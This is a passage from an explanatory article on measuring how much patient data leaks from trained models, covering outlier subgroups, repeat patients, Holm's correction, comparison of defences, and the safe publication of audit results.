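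Pilgram and colleagues also treat a risk as unacceptably high only if both the risk relative to a baseline and the absolute risk exceed their thresholds. This prevents alarm over release A, where the attacker recovers very few people's records. It protects individuals less well, because a group can be below both thresholds and still include one person whose record the attacker recovers every time.

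### Several records from one person

The interval formula assumes that recoveries are independent, an assumption that fails when a patient appears more than once. Suppose the 100 training outliers come from 20 patients with five hospital visits each, and the attack recovers all five visits for 6 patients and none for the rest. The rate is still 30%, but the evidence comes from only 20 people, so the interval runs from 15% to 52% instead of 22% to 40%. The hospital should count patients, and decide in advance whether recovering one visit is enough to count a patient as recovered.

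Repeat visits can also distort the baseline. The diabetes dataset in Tapre's study has 101,766 hospital visits by 71,518 patients, 16,773 of whom appear more than once. If an evaluator splits the visits at random, many patients will have visits in both the training and held-out sets. The attacker can then recover facts about held-out visits from the same patients' training visits, which raises the baseline and makes the gain look too small. Tapre keeps all of a patient's visits on one side of the split.

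People who share a household can raise the same problem, because their addresses, incomes and often ethnicities are linked. Opoku and Banahene treat whole households as the unit in their tests on survey data. For privacy, the right unit is the one the data holder has promised to protect.

### Testing many subgroups

An evaluator who splits the records by outlier status, sex, ethnicity and age band quickly runs dozens of tests. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. Tapre made three attempts at an automatic check, and all three correctly rejected tables with planted leaks. However, the first also rejected the clean table in all nine trials, and the last did so on all five new test splits. Testing 52 to 102 results per table, using groups that were too small, and setting a poorly chosen requirement for the table's usefulness all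 contributed to the last failure.

One remedy is Holm's correction. The evaluator calculates a p-value for each test, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme if nothing leaked. With 54 tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05 / 54, or about 0.0009, to count as evidence of a leak. The next smallest must be below 0.05 / 53, and so on until one fails. Tapre ran 54 tests on each of 50 clean releases. When any significant sign of leakage was enough to reject a release, 13 releases passed without the correction and 47 passed with it.

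Tapre's own check instead passes a group only when the whole interval for its leak is within the tolerance. With a 5% tolerance, that rule passed 46 of the 50 clean releases with or without Holm's correction. With a 2% tolerance, it passed 2, because there was too little data in small groups to establish safety. An evaluator should state whether the procedure controls the risk of blocking a safe release or the risk of passing a leaky one.

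Kulynych and colleagues first use a single test to check whether vulnerability differs between any of the demographic groups. They compare the groups in pairs only if it does, with a correction that limits the share of false findings. They apply these tests to 200 trained models, which gives them far more evidence than a single attack would.

Outlier status overlaps with demographic groups, so testing every combination soon produces groups of two or three people. A practical plan might include one main comparison, outliers against inliers, and a short list of other groups that matter legally or to the hospital's patients. The evaluator can explore more groups afterwards if they report having done so and confirm any surprising finding on new records or training runs.

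### Comparing a defence before and after

A defence can change how much leaks, whose records leak, or both. Suppose the hospital adds noise during training and repeats the attack on the same patients.

| Group | Before: training | Before: held out | Gain | After: training | After: held out | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers (100 in each set) | 30 | 5 | 25.0 points | 20 | 4 | 16.0 points |
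| Inliers (900 in each set) | 18 | 16 | 0.2 points | 15 | 14 | 0.1 points |

The gain on outliers falls by 9 points. If the two attacks had used different patients, the interval for that fall would run from about −5 to 22 points, and the hospital could not tell whether the defence worked. Because the patients are the same, the hospital can count those whose outcome changed. Suppose that 14 of the 30 outliers recovered before the defence are safe afterwards, and 4 that were safe before are now recovered. If the defence had no effect, each of these 18 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would happen only about 3% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the defence helped, though it compares only two trained models. The comparison also identifies four people whom the defended model exposes and the original did not. Training both versions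 repeatedly would show whether this was due to the defence or to chance in training.

A fair comparison of defences keeps everything else as constant as possible. Aerni and colleagues used the same ordinary training records and shadow model assignments for every defence, although they chose different canaries to suit different defences. They also set a minimum accuracy, because a defence could otherwise prevent all leakage by producing a model that predicts nothing. The inlier and outlier groups should also stay fixed. If a defence deletes rare rows and the evaluator then looks for outliers among the remaining rows, other people will become outliers, and the results before and after the defence will describe different groups. People whose rows were deleted should still be counted in their original group and in the total.

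Several studies have found defences that protect some groups more than others. *Privacy for All* (2020) compared the share of members that an attack identified in each group before and after training with differential privacy. Kulynych and colleagues attacked models trained on Texas hospital records. Ordinary logistic regression had an average vulnerability of 1.39%, with no significant difference between racial groups. With a fairness constraint that makes positive predictions about equally common in each group, average vulnerability fell to 1.24%, but a significant difference appeared between the largest group and three smaller ones. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* found that some fairness methods lowered the risk to particular subgroups, while others shifted it unevenly.

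The gap between inliers and outliers can also widen while both groups become safer. In tests by Sun and colleagues, an attacker gained little or nothing by targeting unusual texts when the generator had no privacy protection. Differential privacy reduced average leakage at every setting, but reduced it more for random records than for unusual ones, which remained easier to detect. If a defence cuts the attacker's gain on inliers from 20 points to 2 and on outliers from 20 to 10, the ratio of outlier gain to inlier gain rises from 1 to 5 although both groups are better off. Reporting only the ratio would make a useful defence look harmful.

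### Publishing results without exposing people

Detailed results can help attackers, who can learn from the hospital's table that reconstructions are right 30% of the time for outliers and 2% of the time for inliers. They then know whom to target and which guesses to trust. Because the outlier score uses only public fields, they can also work out who is likely to be an outlier. Hiding the group results would give little protection, though, since attackers could still see which people look unusual and target them first. It would also allow the reassuring averages that Kulynych and colleagues call "privacy-washing".

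Results for very small groups are more dangerous. An attacker who reads "patients over 90 with genotype A/A: 2 of 2 recovered" learns that the guesses about those two people are correct. Overlapping groups can reveal the same thing by subtraction. If a hospital publishes 30 recoveries among its 100 most atypical patients and 29 among its 99 most atypical, anyone who can identify the 100th patient learns that the attack succeeded on that person. Using a few widely spaced thresholds and a minimum group size limits this risk.

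Answering many questions about the same records is also risky. Opoku and Banahene show that an outsider allowed unlimited queries to a protected audit sample can reconstruct it. If the answers are precise enough, one method needs about half as many queries as there are records, or around 500 for an audit of 1,000 patients. A data holder should therefore fix the list of published results in advance and refuse further breakdowns of the same sample.

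The guidance from Pilgram and colleagues and from Golob and colleagues does not settle who should see which results. Given the risks, it seems reasonable for the hospital to publish the group sizes, rates, gains and intervals, and keep each patient's outlier score and attack result private. A regulator or independent auditor can examine the individual results under a duty of confidentiality. If the model is not yet public, the hospital can also use those results to reduce the leak, then repeat the whole procedure with new held-out patients and publish the figures for the version it releases.
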